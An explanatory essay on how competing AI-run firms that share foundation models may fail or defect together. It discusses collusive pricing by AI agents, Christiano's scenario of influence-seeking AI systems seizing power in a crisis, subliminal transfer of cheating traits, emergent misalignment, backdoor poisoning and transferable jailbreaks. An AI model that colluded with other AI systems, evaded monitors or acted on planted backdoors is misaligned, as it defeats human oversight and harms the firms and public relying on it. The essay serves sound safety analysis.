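# Shared foundation models and correlated behaviour among competing AI-run organizations

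## Why rivalry is expected to restrain AI-run organizations

A foundation model is a large AI model trained on broad data that many organizations, including competing firms, can adapt to their own uses. Sharing a model matters more when AI agents make most of a firm's operating decisions than when the model only drafts emails. Many people expect competition to keep such AI-run firms in line, because rivals would notice cheating, punish it and refuse to join in. But rivals that share a model might all overlook the same cheating, or all take part in it. Few researchers have studied this. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), which surveys work connecting AI safety research with AI ethics research, counts only six papers on collusion, correlated failures and failed coordination among AI systems, fewer than on any other theme in the survey.

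### From a general model to a firm

Most of today's AI agents run on large language models, which are networks with hundreds of billions of adjustable numbers that a developer first trains to predict the next word in a text. As *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) explains, the developer then fine-tunes the model, which means training it further toward particular behaviour, such as giving answers that human raters would score highly or that fit a written set of principles. A system prompt adds standing instructions, which users generally cannot see, and filters may alter the output. The model becomes an agent when it also gets tools (a browser, an email account, a payment card) and makes its own plans to carry out a general instruction. The underlying foundation model is the organization's base model. Hadfield and Koh compare the designer to someone writing a contract, who can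 never specify every case, and conclude that nobody can be sure what the finished agent optimizes.

An operator can run a business on an existing model by adding little more than instructions and tools. In *Project Vend* (2025), the AI company Anthropic and a startup, Andon Labs, put a version of Anthropic's model Claude in charge of a small office shop, which lost money at first. For the second phase, the team switched to newer versions of Claude, rewrote the instructions and added tools such as a customer database and an inventory system that showed what each item had cost. The loss-making weeks largely disappeared, although nobody had trained a model specially for shopkeeping. A competing shop could have quite different instructions and tools and still have the same model making its decisions.

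Andon Labs has since opened a San Francisco store, Andon Market, which launched in April 2026 under an agent named Luna that runs on Claude. According to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026), Luna had a $100,000 budget, a corporate card and an instruction to turn a profit, and it chose the stock and interviewed about 20 applicants. In the lab's businesses, according to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (2026), a lead agent acts as chief executive, sub-agents handle purchasing, customer messages and logistics, and human employees do the physical work.

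Humans still step in. At Andon Market, one worker arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts before lab staff prompted Luna to look up its own attendance policy. Luna then recommended dismissing the worker, and the staff reviewed and carried out the decision. As of September 2026, neither the store nor the ventures on Pion, a platform Andon Labs launched that month, had made a profit. On Pion, a person sets the strategy and a coordinating agent assigns tasks to models with access to email, phones and bank accounts, according to *Теперь ИИ-агентам доверили самим вести бизнес* (Darth Sahara, 2026), published on the Russian site iXBT. *This Startup Wants to Buy a Company* (Gil, 2026) reports that another startup, Skyfall AI, wants to buy a small online business for up to $1 million and let its AI run much of it, including pricing and finance.

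An AI-run organization is a firm or agency in which AI agents make most of the operating decisions. The ones just described are shops and small ventures. Powerful AI-run firms do not exist yet, so claims about how rivalry would restrain them rely heavily on reasoning from human markets.

### The argument from rivalry

Rivalry is expected to restrain AI-run organizations because competing firms watch each other, and each stands to gain when a competitor's misconduct comes to light. A firm caught in a breach (a single act of breaking a rule, agreement or duty for gain) loses reputation and future business, and may lose a lawsuit. It could try to bring its rivals into the scheme, but they have their own interests, and any of them might do better by denouncing it. Defection, the general term for such rule-breaking, is therefore rarely worthwhile, so even an agent with no scruples would hold back.

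In WIRED's *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else* (2023), David Brin, a science-fiction writer who trained as a physicist, argues that powerful people have only ever been restrained by competing with one another in arenas with rules, such as markets and courts. He proposes extending this method to machines. Each advanced AI would have a registered identity tied to specific hardware. An AI that exposed another's wrongdoing would earn rewards such as extra memory or processing power, and people and other AIs would refuse to do business with any AI that could not prove its identity. Brin favours this approach because he thinks other AI systems can keep up with AI, while legislators and agencies are too slow.

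In *How to Count AIs*, the legal scholars Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose an "algorithmic corporation" that humans own and AIs run, and that can hold property and be sued in its own name. They expect such a firm to generally obey the law even if none of its AI managers cares about lawfulness, because paying damages would drain the money and computing power they need for whatever they do care about. Firms that govern themselves badly would run out of both and disappear. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) similarly predicts that AI systems that fail to cooperate will lose their users, get into trouble with regulators or lose out to more cooperative alternatives.

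However, the same paper cites experiments in which pricing agents running on language models settled on prices above the competitive level, and it acknowledges that decentralization alone guarantees nothing. Competitors can find it profitable to stop competing, so anyone who defends the argument from rivalry has to explain why they would not. The usual explanation is that they differ from one another, as in Eric Drexler's argument that diverse AI systems will not collude.

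### Two assumptions about independence

The argument assumes that if each rival has reason to expose a breach, at least one will. Having many competitors makes this plausible, since only one needs to be both attentive and honest, but it holds only if they decide independently. This requires independent conduct, meaning that the rivals do not all defect at the same time, and independent detection, meaning that they do not all miss the same breach. Either condition can fail while the other holds. Every member of a price cartel knows about the price-fixing, but nobody reports it because all of them take part. In a market of honest firms with one cheat, the cheat can still prosper if the honest firms share a weakness that keeps them from detecting the cheating.

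Engineers and economists rely on similar assumptions elsewhere. "Defence in depth" means stacking several imperfect safety measures on an AI system so that one holds when another fails. Dung and Mai (2025) point out that its success depends on how far the failures are uncorrelated. Hadfield and Koh note that market prices can still be right when AI shopping agents misjudge what their owners want, provided that each buyer is small and the mistakes are independent and average zero. If many agents lean toward the same marketplace, the errors no longer cancel.

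For detection there is a more exact result. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) models a fleet of AI monitors that share a foundation model and hence a "blind direction", a kind of change that all of them see poorly. Textbook statistics shows the size of the problem. Suppose that each monitor's reading has an error with variance σ², and that any two errors have correlation r. The average of N readings then has an error variance of

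σ² (r + (1 − r)/N).

The second term shrinks as N grows, but the first stays constant. When r is 0.3, a hundred monitors do about as well as three independent ones, and a million do hardly better. The paper concludes that extra copies of one monitor do not help along the shared blind direction, and that only monitors of a different kind reduce the first term. This is a theorem about a model of monitoring, so it does not establish how large r is between real firms. It does show that the number of competitors is a poor measure of how well they monitor each other.

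Brin saw part of this. In *Can dumb apes plan for future AI demigods?* (2023), he says rivalry depends on top-level AIs being separate individuals, and in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Come About?* he calls for "diversity of types, designs and minds". Yet the WIRED essay counts it as an advantage that "the watchers are made of the same stuff as the watched". That similarity does help with speed, but it makes detection harder if both sides run on one base model, because a registry can give two agents separate names and hardware without giving them separate judgement.

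Ownership is also a poor guide to whether AI-run firms are rivals. Andon Labs runs its San Francisco store on Claude and Mona, the agent at its café, on Google's Gemini, according to Mint's *AI isn't just another tech revolution*. The troubling case is many owners using the same model. Arbel and colleagues ask whether eighteen copies of a model count as one agent or eighteen. Their answer depends on the copies' goals, because AIs that control a firm's resources will want to share that control only with AIs that have the same goals. On that reasoning, if the AI managers of two competing firms had the same goals, the firms' legal separation would not show that they were rivals.

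### Punishing a breach later and blocking it now

Most of the penalties in the argument come after the misconduct. A shop that overcharges today loses customers next month, and this deters the shop because it needs their business. Economists study this trade-off as a repeated game, in which cheating is profitable only if the immediate gain exceeds the value of the future business lost.

An AI-run firm would have little to fear from a ruined reputation if a single breach gave it lasting control of the payment network its competitors depend on, or of the agency that would investigate it. Nobody would then be in a position to act against it. Brin's outlaws, with whom no decent firm will deal, suffer only while they need to deal with someone. He does ask for AIs of roughly equal strength, which would help, but a breach of this kind would end that equality. The researcher Paul Christiano described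 the human side of this problem in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP. He said that once people have delegated their work to a collective of AI systems much more powerful than they are, the collective could stop them from reversing the decision.

The only restraint on a breach like that is a rival able to stop it while it is happening. Both assumptions therefore matter far more. When punishment can wait, a shared blind spot may do little damage, because an auditor or a customer may find the problem months later and the penalty will still be effective. When the breach has to be blocked at once, a blind spot that lasts only as long as the breach is enough to let it succeed. Independent conduct also matters more, because a rival busy with its own breach will not defend anyone.

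### Christiano's correlated automation failure

Paul Christiano (2019) gave an early statement of the worry in *What failure looks like*. He imagines an economy that has handed much of its work to AI systems, some of which have come to seek influence for its own sake. At first they gain it by being useful and looking harmless. Occasionally one fails badly, as when an automated corporation takes the money and runs. People deal with these small failures, perhaps so well that no medium-sized one ever occurs to warn them. In time society depends on these systems so much that it could not recover if many of them failed together, which Christiano calls a correlated automation failure. The systems may then gain more influence by securing a strong position after a collapse than by continuing to behave well. He expects the trigger to be a moment of weakness, such as a war or a serious cyberattack.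 A few systems go wrong, their failures enlarge the shock, and the larger shock pushes others into conditions their training did not prepare them for.

In the comments under the post, the researcher Richard Ngo replied with what is in effect the argument from rivalry, that the systems with the most influence also have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they should police each other. He wrote that every world leader could launch a coup on the same day, but that this does not make it likely. Wei Dai replied that such things can happen without much coordination, citing China's Warlord Era, when many military commanders broke away and took power. Ngo's eventual position was that joint action looks difficult if each AI system has about as much power as a company today, and fairly easy if each has as much as a country.

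In Christiano's story, the systems fail together because they face the same shock and the same change in incentives, even if they don't share a model. A shared base model would be a further common cause of joint failure or defection, and it bears directly on Ngo's doubt. Company-sized systems may find it hard to agree to defect together, but they would not need to agree if they were already disposed to respond to the same situation in the same way.

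### Blind spots, goals and exploits

A shared model might pass on three different things, and each defeats the argument by its own route.

A blind spot is a kind of case that a model reliably misjudges or overlooks. If every firm has the same blind spot, a breach that falls inside it goes unpunished because no competitor recognizes it, and several firms may commit it unintentionally. Project Vend provided a small example within a single business, where Anthropic gave a shopkeeping agent an AI "CEO" that ran on the same underlying model. When an employee proposed fixing a price in advance for a large quantity of onions, neither agent objected, and a human had to tell them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. The CEO also approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic attributed the blind spots the two agents shared to their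 common model. That explanation is plausible, but nobody tested it by using a supervisor with a different base model, and many people don't know about the onion law either.

Shared goals can keep rivals from restraining each other even when they see a breach. If the shared model leads agents in every firm to pursue the same outcome in the world rather than their own firm's profit, an agent that sees a competitor defect to bring about that outcome has no reason to stop it and some reason to help.

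An exploit is an input or hidden flaw that makes a model act against its operator's wishes. Whoever finds one that works on the base model can use it against many firms at once, including the firms that were supposed to raise the alarm. Staff at Anthropic persuaded the shopkeeping agent to announce that one of their colleagues had become the company's CEO, based on a vote for which they offered no evidence. Lichtenberg reports that a later Andon Labs agent refused a request that a *Fortune* editor sent in a forged letter on hotel letterhead. A trick that works on a single shop causes a little embarrassment and the loss of some stock, but it might also work on competitors that share the shop's base model.

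## How competing organizations come to run on the same models

Two rival shops share a base model if both owners buy access to it from the same developer. Larger firms often get their model through other companies, so two competitors can use the same one without either knowing.

### From the developer to the firm

Few companies can afford to train a leading foundation model. Those that can, such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, sell access through an API, which lets a customer's software send requests to the model and receive answers. Cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft resell models from several developers. Software vendors also build models into products, such as tools that assess insurance claims, and the firms that buy these products add their own data and instructions. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) found that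 63% of the financial companies it surveyed ran some internal workflows on external foundation models.

Suppose two insurers compete for the same customers. One buys its claims tool from a software vendor, and the other builds its own on a model it rents through a cloud company. Their contracts name no common supplier, yet the vendor and the cloud company may both be supplying the same developer's model. The vendor may not tell its customers which model it uses, and it can switch models later. If one insurer buys an auditing product from a third company as an independent check, that product may run on the same model too.

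A vendor can also take an open-weight model, one whose parameters the developer has published for anyone to download, train it further and sell it under a new name. The coding company Cursor did this in March 2026 with Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Cursor's announcement of the resulting model, Composer 2, didn't mention Kimi, and the company confirmed the connection after a user spotted Kimi's name in a model identifier. Until then, a firm using Composer 2 and a competitor using Kimi directly would have had good reason to think their models were unrelated.

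### How concentrated the suppliers are

The most detailed figures come from British finance, where two regulators, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, survey firms every two years. In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), the top three suppliers accounted for 44% of the third-party models reported by 118 firms. The next edition, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), covers 196 firms. According to a law firm's summary, Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), the three largest sellers of access to models account for 54% of reported provider relationships, and the three largest cloud and computing companies account for 79%.

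The rise from 44% to 54% is weak evidence that concentration has grown, because the 44% is a share of models and the 54% is a share of relationships. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) also notes that the mix of respondents and the scope of the questions changed, and that most of the detailed findings come from the 105 firms that completed the full survey.

A top-three share also doesn't determine how likely two competitors are to share a supplier. If the three leaders were equally large, each would have 18% of the relationships, and the chance that two relationships picked at random involve the same leader would be about 10% (3 × 0.18²). If one leader had almost the whole 54%, the chance would be about 29% (0.54²). Two firms are even more likely to share at least one supplier when each has several.

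The Cambridge survey is more relevant because it counts firms. OpenAI supplied 76% of the financial companies, Google 57%, Anthropic 35% and the Chinese developer DeepSeek 15%. The chance that two of these companies picked at random both use OpenAI is about 58% (0.76²). Among regulators, 48% used OpenAI, so the chance that a random company and a random regulator both use it is about 36%. This overlap matters for the argument from rivalry. A competitor that notices a breach usually needs an authority to act on its complaint, and the authority's AI may have the same blind spot as the offender's.

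These percentages overstate the problem in one respect, because two OpenAI customers may use different models or use the same one for unrelated jobs. Most of the firms are also far from being AI-run. In the UK survey, 80% of respondents had deployed AI agents, but only 2% had agents with broad autonomy, and most agents recommended actions that humans then decided on. The supplier percentages show which suppliers AI-run firms would probably start with if financial companies handed more of their decisions to AI without changing them.

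Firms also know much less about the AI they buy than about the AI they build. Lewis Silkin reports that 77% relied on deep technical understanding for systems they had developed internally, against 24% for third-party systems, where most relied on the vendor's assurances and contract terms. Third-party systems made up 39% of all reported AI systems but 53% of those with the highest stakes. In its reply to a parliamentary inquiry, the Bank of England described a consortium of public and private members, set up in 2025, that is working on issues including concentration risks from model providers.

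### Different providers, similar weaknesses

Firms commonly use several suppliers to reduce their dependence on any one of them, but *The AI Resilience Challenge* (Zurich Insurance Group and University of St. Gallen, November 23, 2026) disputes how much this helps. Cueto's *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together* (2026) explains that the study distinguishes concentration from correlation. Concentration means that many organizations rely on the same providers, models or infrastructure, so one disruption affects them all. Correlation means that systems with no common provider still fail in similar ways because they have similar data, architecture or decision logic.

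A firm with several AI contracts can be exposed to both concentration and correlation. Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) notes that separate applications may depend on one underlying model, a concentration that the list of vendors conceals. With correlation, every system may keep running while making similar bad decisions, so no outage alerts anyone. Cueto reports that the pattern might emerge only through insurance claims, complaints, regulatory action or lawsuits at different companies. Such evidence would come too late to stop a breach in progress.

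The study also sorts AI risks into four zones by how well people understand them and how far losses could spread. The first zone is for limited losses that existing insurance can in principle cover, and the fourth is for systemic losses whose causes and scale nobody can determine in advance. A failure at a model supplier fits the second zone, which is for risks with an identifiable cause that can hit many companies at once. A blind spot that competitors unknowingly share is closer to the fourth zone.

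The study provides little evidence of how common shared weaknesses are. The researchers interviewed 36 Zurich executives and 14 outside specialists. Netzwoche's *HSG und Zurich warnen vor schwer erkennbaren KI-Risiken* (2026) describes the framework as conceptual and notes that it gives no probabilities of failure. Moneycab's *Versicherer Zurich warnt in Studie vor KI-Risiken* says that Zurich commissioned the study. It also reports the stronger conclusion that different AI products mostly rest on similar data and assumptions, so diversification gives false security. Interviews can show that specialists believe this, but testing it would require giving the products the same cases and comparing their errors.

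Other work on insurance supports the reasoning but does not provide that test. Allianz Commercial, another insurer, warns that AI systems in many industries rely on the same language models, training data and data centres, according to IT-Online's *Reported AI losses understate true risk* (2026). AI would not rank among the top 20 causes of loss in Allianz's current claims data, although Allianz argues that many AI losses are recorded under other headings, such as cyber. Insurers have good reason to look for correlation early, because their business depends on customers' losses being largely independent, and they also have a commercial interest in the subject.

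### Distillation between developers

Even models from rival developers can be related. One route is distillation, which means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The developer collects a large set of questions, has the teacher answer them and trains the student to give the same answers. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean set out the standard version in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). For an input x, the teacher assigns a probability p_T(y|x) to each possible output y, and training adjusts the student's probabilities p_S(y|x) to reduce

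−Σ p_T(y|x) log p_S(y|x),

where the sum runs over all outputs. This quantity is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. The student therefore learns which wrong answers the teacher finds nearly right, as well as which answer it prefers. A developer that can reach a rival's model only through an API often sees just the finished text. It can still train on that text, and with enough of it the student picks up much of the teacher's way of solving problems.

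In January 2025, DeepSeek openly fine-tuned smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family and Meta's Llama family on about 800,000 training examples prepared with its R1 model. If one company chose a Qwen version and its competitor chose a Llama version, both would be using models that learned their reasoning from R1, even though the base models came from rival developers on different continents.

Developers can also distill a model against its owner's wishes. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Developers that copy a model this way have a reason to hide it, so a rule requiring them to disclose a model's lineage (which models it came from) would be hard to enforce.

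How similar distillation makes two models depends on the examples the student learns from. If the teacher supplied only solutions to mathematics problems, the student may behave little like it when negotiating with a supplier, and most of the student's training still comes from other sources. Shared lineage is therefore a reason to suspect that two models share weaknesses, but someone would still have to check.

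### Updates, outages and legal orders

Firms that depend on the same model also have to switch versions at around the same time, when the developer retires one version and replaces it with the next. They can often stay on the old version for a while, but not indefinitely. The switch may affect how the model treats competitors as well as how accurate it is, since in business simulations a new version has behaved differently towards competitors than the old one did.

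An outage at a shared supplier can also disrupt many organizations at once. The insurer Tokio Marine HCC describes a configuration error at Microsoft's cloud service Azure that disrupted logins and applications in multiple regions on October 29, 2025. On November 18, an internal change at Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for a large number of websites, cut off access to many of them. Zurich's study uses a 2024 case in which a faulty update to security software disabled about 8.5 million devices. None of these failures began in an AI model, but a similar fault at a model supplier would leave an AI-run firm without its decision makers and possibly its monitors.

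A government can have the same effect with a legal order. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until July 1. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) recounts the episode and concludes that the result is a licensing system in practice, although a June executive order had called for a voluntary framework for government access to new models and disclaimed any licensing requirement. OpenAI also limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. A single government can therefore be a common cause of changes at firms that buy from different US developers.

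For 19 days, any firm that relied on one of the withdrawn models had to use something else or do without. A firm that used the model for routine work might have lost some efficiency. One that used it to watch for fraud or check other agents' work would have had a weaker defence at the same time as its competitors, and they would all have known it. That resembles the moment of weakness in Christiano's story, when one shock changes the situation of many AI systems together. Firms also have few comparable models to switch to, so competitors that had used different models could end up on the same substitute.

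Preparation would reduce the harm, but it is uneven. In the UK survey, firms rated many of their cloud relationships as both highly critical and hard to replace, but only a minority had tested a plan for leaving.

One advantage of organizations sharing a model is that a developer that discovers an exploit in it can fix it for all of its API customers at once, whereas unrelated models would each need their own fix.

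### Several developers, open weights and second suppliers

No single developer supplies everyone. In the Cambridge survey, 24% of the financial companies did not use OpenAI, and well over half did not use Anthropic. In the UK figures, 46% of the relationships with model providers were with providers outside the top three. As long as several developers offer models of similar quality, competitors can choose different ones, and a customer who distrusts one developer can switch to another.

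A firm that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can keep its version even if the developer updates or withdraws the model, so competitors using the same model need not all change versions at once. They can also train the model differently. However, they still start with the same flaws, and if someone discovers an exploit, each firm has to install the fix itself. Attackers can also study the published weights.

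Many firms already use more than one supplier. In the Cambridge data, at least 33% of the financial companies must use both OpenAI and Google, because the shares using each (76% and 57%) add up to 133%. Software can make switching easier. Mondaq's *Frontier AI And Cyber Resilience* summarizes a Financial Conduct Authority review and a Bank of England article on AI for cyber defence. It describes "orchestration layers" that coordinate different tools and reduce a firm's early dependence on one model or vendor.

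A second supplier protects a firm against an outage, but it can make overlap between competitors more likely. In a market with three equally popular developers, two competitors that each pick one at random will have the same developer a third of the time. If each picks two, they are certain to share at least one. The overlap does less harm when each firm uses one of its models to check the other, because the second model may catch a breach that the shared one misses. But if both firms assign the same models to the same jobs, such as one developer's model for pricing and another's for compliance, they are as closely matched as two firms that share a single supplier.

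## What an organization inherits from its base model

Two competitors that use the same model for the same job still give it different instructions and records. How similarly their agents behave depends on how much of that behaviour comes from the model's developer and how much from each firm.

### Five layers of conduct

An agent's behaviour is built up in layers, the first two of which come from the model's developer. Pretraining on next-word prediction gives the model most of its knowledge and abilities. Post-training then turns it into a usable assistant through fine-tuning and, usually, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, a second model learns to predict human raters' judgments, and the first is trained to produce outputs that the second rates highly. In a variant called RLAIF, an AI system does some or all of the judging.

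Firms that rent the same version of a model share both of these layers completely. The third layer is fine-tuning on the firm's own records or past decisions. It can make competitors' agents behave differently, but it is optional, and if a software vendor does it, all of that vendor's customers get the same result. The fourth layer, the instructions and tools, belongs to the firm and is the easiest to change. The last layer is the situation the agent faces, such as its customers, prices and messages. Much of this differs between firms too, although a market crash or a new law affects them all at once.

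A firm that downloads an open-weight model can rework more of it. Cursor, for example, put Kimi K2.5 through further pretraining, a short round of fine-tuning and large-scale reinforcement learning (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*). But firms mostly train their agents on everyday business, which doesn't include events like a competitor's breach. In such cases, which matter most to the argument from rivalry, an agent probably relies more than usual on what it got from the model's developer.

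### Blind spots from pretraining

If few documents in the pretraining data describe a certain kind of fraud, or if the fraud appeared after the developer collected the data, the model may treat it as ordinary trade. If most writing about a harmful accounting practice describes it as harmless, the model will probably describe it that way too. Post-training may not correct these errors, because the people who rate the model's answers may not know about the problem either. Every firm that rents the model then starts with the same errors, and a firm corrects them only if its own data or instructions happen to cover the case.

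The most direct evidence concerns cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgment. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on two sets of instruction data. They fine-tuned each model on each set three times and measured 32 biases in the resulting models. To test for anchoring, for example, they asked a model to choose an allocation level, with and without first asking whether it would go above 74%.

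The models' biases depended more on their base model than on the instruction data used to fine-tune them. The bias profiles of models with the same base were on average about 11% closer together than those of models with different bases, compared with about 4% for models with the same instruction data. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fine-tuned showed the same pattern.

An 11% difference is modest, so versions of one model evidently still differ a good deal. These models are also small and old by 2026 standards. But the result suggests that two competitors cannot rely on separate fine-tuning data to make their agents' misjudgments independent.

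*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "monoculture collapse" for when agents built on similar models are vulnerable to the same inputs. The paper is concerned with agents inside one organization, whose managers control all of them and could replace some. Competitors have no common manager, and a firm that discovers the weakness in its own agent may not know that its rivals' agents have it too.

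### Traits that spread through training data

If a developer accidentally trains a goal into a model, every firm that rents the model gets that goal too. Models that have since diverged can still pick up a common trait if firms train them on text that another model wrote, even if the text has nothing to do with the trait.

Cloud and colleagues reported this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. They instructed a teacher model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They then discarded any output containing anything but numbers and fine-tuned a student model on the rest. The student came to prefer owls. Screening the data for owls could not have prevented this, because the data did not mention any.

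Later experiments passed on more worrying traits. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) used a chess environment in which a model can beat its opponent only by tampering with the game. They altered a teacher's internal activity until it tried to cheat in nearly every game, then trained students on 100,000 of its number sequences. The students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for students trained on numbers from models without the cheating trait. In another test, the teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. Students trained only on its numbers did the same for 23.5% of such prompts and never for other prompts. A disposition that appears only under certain conditions can spread this way, and testers are likely to miss it unless they create those conditions.

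In the main versions of both experiments, the students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next number, as in standard distillation, and not just from the numbers themselves.

Cloud and colleagues' explanation depends on the teacher and student having started as the same network. In simplified form, let θ be the student's parameters and θ + δ the teacher's, where δ is the small change that gave the teacher its trait. On any input, the outputs of the two models differ by about Jδ, where J is the matrix that describes how the outputs respond to small changes in the parameters. If the student trains to reduce the squared difference, one small step of size η changes its parameters by

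ηJᵀJδ.

The dot product of this step with δ is η‖Jδ‖², which cannot be negative. Imitating the teacher on any input, even a list of numbers, therefore never moves the student away from the change that gave the teacher its trait, and usually moves it closer. The argument covers only small changes and does not predict which traits will transfer. It also fails if the student is an unrelated network, because the teacher's parameters are then not a small step away from the student's.

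In most experiments, the effect is much weaker between unrelated models. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to count letters, then trained students on its answers to unrelated questions. A student with the same base model improved from 27.3% to 59.8% accuracy at counting letters. A student built on a different model, Nemotron, scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for its control. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen model with a preference for cats wrote a million number sequences. After training on them, a Qwen student named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers. A Llama student, which had never named cats before training, did so in only a few percent.

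Tang, Anand and Paulo made the most systematic comparison in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026). They used small research models whose starting parameters and training data they could vary separately, and compared each student with control students trained on numbers from a model without the preference.

| Teacher and student | Runs in which the student beat every control | Median rise in preference in those runs (percentage points) |
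|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting parameters, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different starting parameters and data | 37% | 2.5 |
| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

The effect does not require a shared base model, but it is usually small without one. The main exception is natural-language text. Tang and colleagues cite two studies that used filtered text to pass preferences between model families, and such text resembles a firm's training data more closely than lists of numbers do.

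Subliminal learning may also be fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that it depends heavily on the system prompt. In one test, they fine-tuned a student under a prompt that called it ChatGPT. The student mentioned wolves, the teacher's favourite, in 97.9% of answers under the same prompt, but in only 13% without it, not far above the original model's 8.9%. A firm that writes its own instructions might therefore suppress an inherited trait without knowing about it. Nief and colleagues also concluded that the effect occurs only with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on to the model, but Tang and colleagues produced it while training all of a model's parameters.

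Competitors could acquire the same flaw by buying training data from the same source. Suppose a data company sells examples written by a model with a hidden tendency to cheat, after removing every example that involves cheating. Customers whose agents share that model's base model could still acquire the tendency. Customers with other base models would probably be safer, but how much safer would depend on whether the examples were numbers, code or prose.

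### Emergent misalignment

Firms can also give their agents similar bad dispositions through their own fine-tuning. In emergent misalignment, training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in many unrelated situations. Betley and colleagues first showed this in 2025, when models they trained on insecure code went on to endorse AI dominance and extremist politics. A business might cause this by accident if it trained a sales agent on the records of its least scrupulous salespeople.

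*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that, in one test, fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised the share of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%.

In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) studied where misalignment spreads. They trained models on bad answers from one of twelve categories, each combining a topic (medicine, finance or sports) with a task (advice, tutoring, critique or summarization), and tested them on all twelve. Misalignment spread more easily to other topics than to other tasks, so a model trained to give bad medical advice was more likely to give bad financial advice than to write a misleading summary. Misalignment also passed from a teacher to a student with the same starting model, even when the student wrote all the training text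 and the teacher only scored it.

Different base models offer little protection here. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites work that found emergent misalignment in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, which come from three developers. If competitors trained different models on similar records of bad conduct, the records would be the common cause of any resulting misalignment. The base model may still influence which situations lead to misaligned behaviour. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity on a test question before the narrow training could predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. Firms that trained the same base model on similar records might therefore see it fail on similar questions.

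### Poisoned data and transferable attacks

Some weaknesses enter a model before any firm uses it. Developers take much of their pretraining data from the public web, where an attacker can publish documents that teach a model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models and found that about 250 documents were enough to install a test backdoor in models of every size they tried, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. For the largest, those documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Researchers had often assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison. The test backdoor only made the models produce gibberish, and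 today's leading models are far larger, so it is uncertain how many documents an attacker would need to plant a more useful backdoor in one of them.

A backdoor in the base model also has to survive the firm's own training. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) describes backdoors that persisted through extensive fine-tuning on clean data. Zhan and colleagues saw a steeper decline when they put a backdoor into three models and then trained each one for software work, as an honest firm might. The backdoor worked every time at first, but only 7% to 20% of the time after fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning then left the rate almost unchanged. When they prepared the backdoor to withstand later training, it still worked 22% to 76% of the time at the end of training.

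If 20% of attack inputs succeed against each competitor, the risk to the group depends on how much those inputs overlap. When the same inputs work at every firm, an attacker who finds one can use it against all of them. Few inputs will work everywhere if each firm's training leaves it vulnerable to a different fifth. Zhan and colleagues attacked one model at a time, so their results don't show how much overlap to expect.

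Attackers can also exploit weaknesses that nobody planted. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) used publicly released models to prepare jailbreaks, then tried them on fine-tuned versions they had not been able to query beforehand. Their strongest attack succeeded 63% to 89% of the time across eight base models, and 54% to 76% of the time against versions that had also gone through RLHF. Because the attacker does not need to practise on the firm's own system, the firm gets no warning from failed attempts.

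The attack usually worked best against versions of the model used to prepare it. But it often succeeded more than 60% of the time against versions of other models, so using a different base model only partly protected a competitor.

### When developers train their models in the same way

Separate developers may also produce models with similar weaknesses because they use the same alignment techniques, or methods for making a model behave as intended. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) compares seven such techniques and examines which might fail under each of seven conditions. These conditions include sudden jumps in AI capability, models that learn early on to feign good behaviour, collusion between AI systems, emergent misalignment, and tasks where judging an answer is no easier than producing one.

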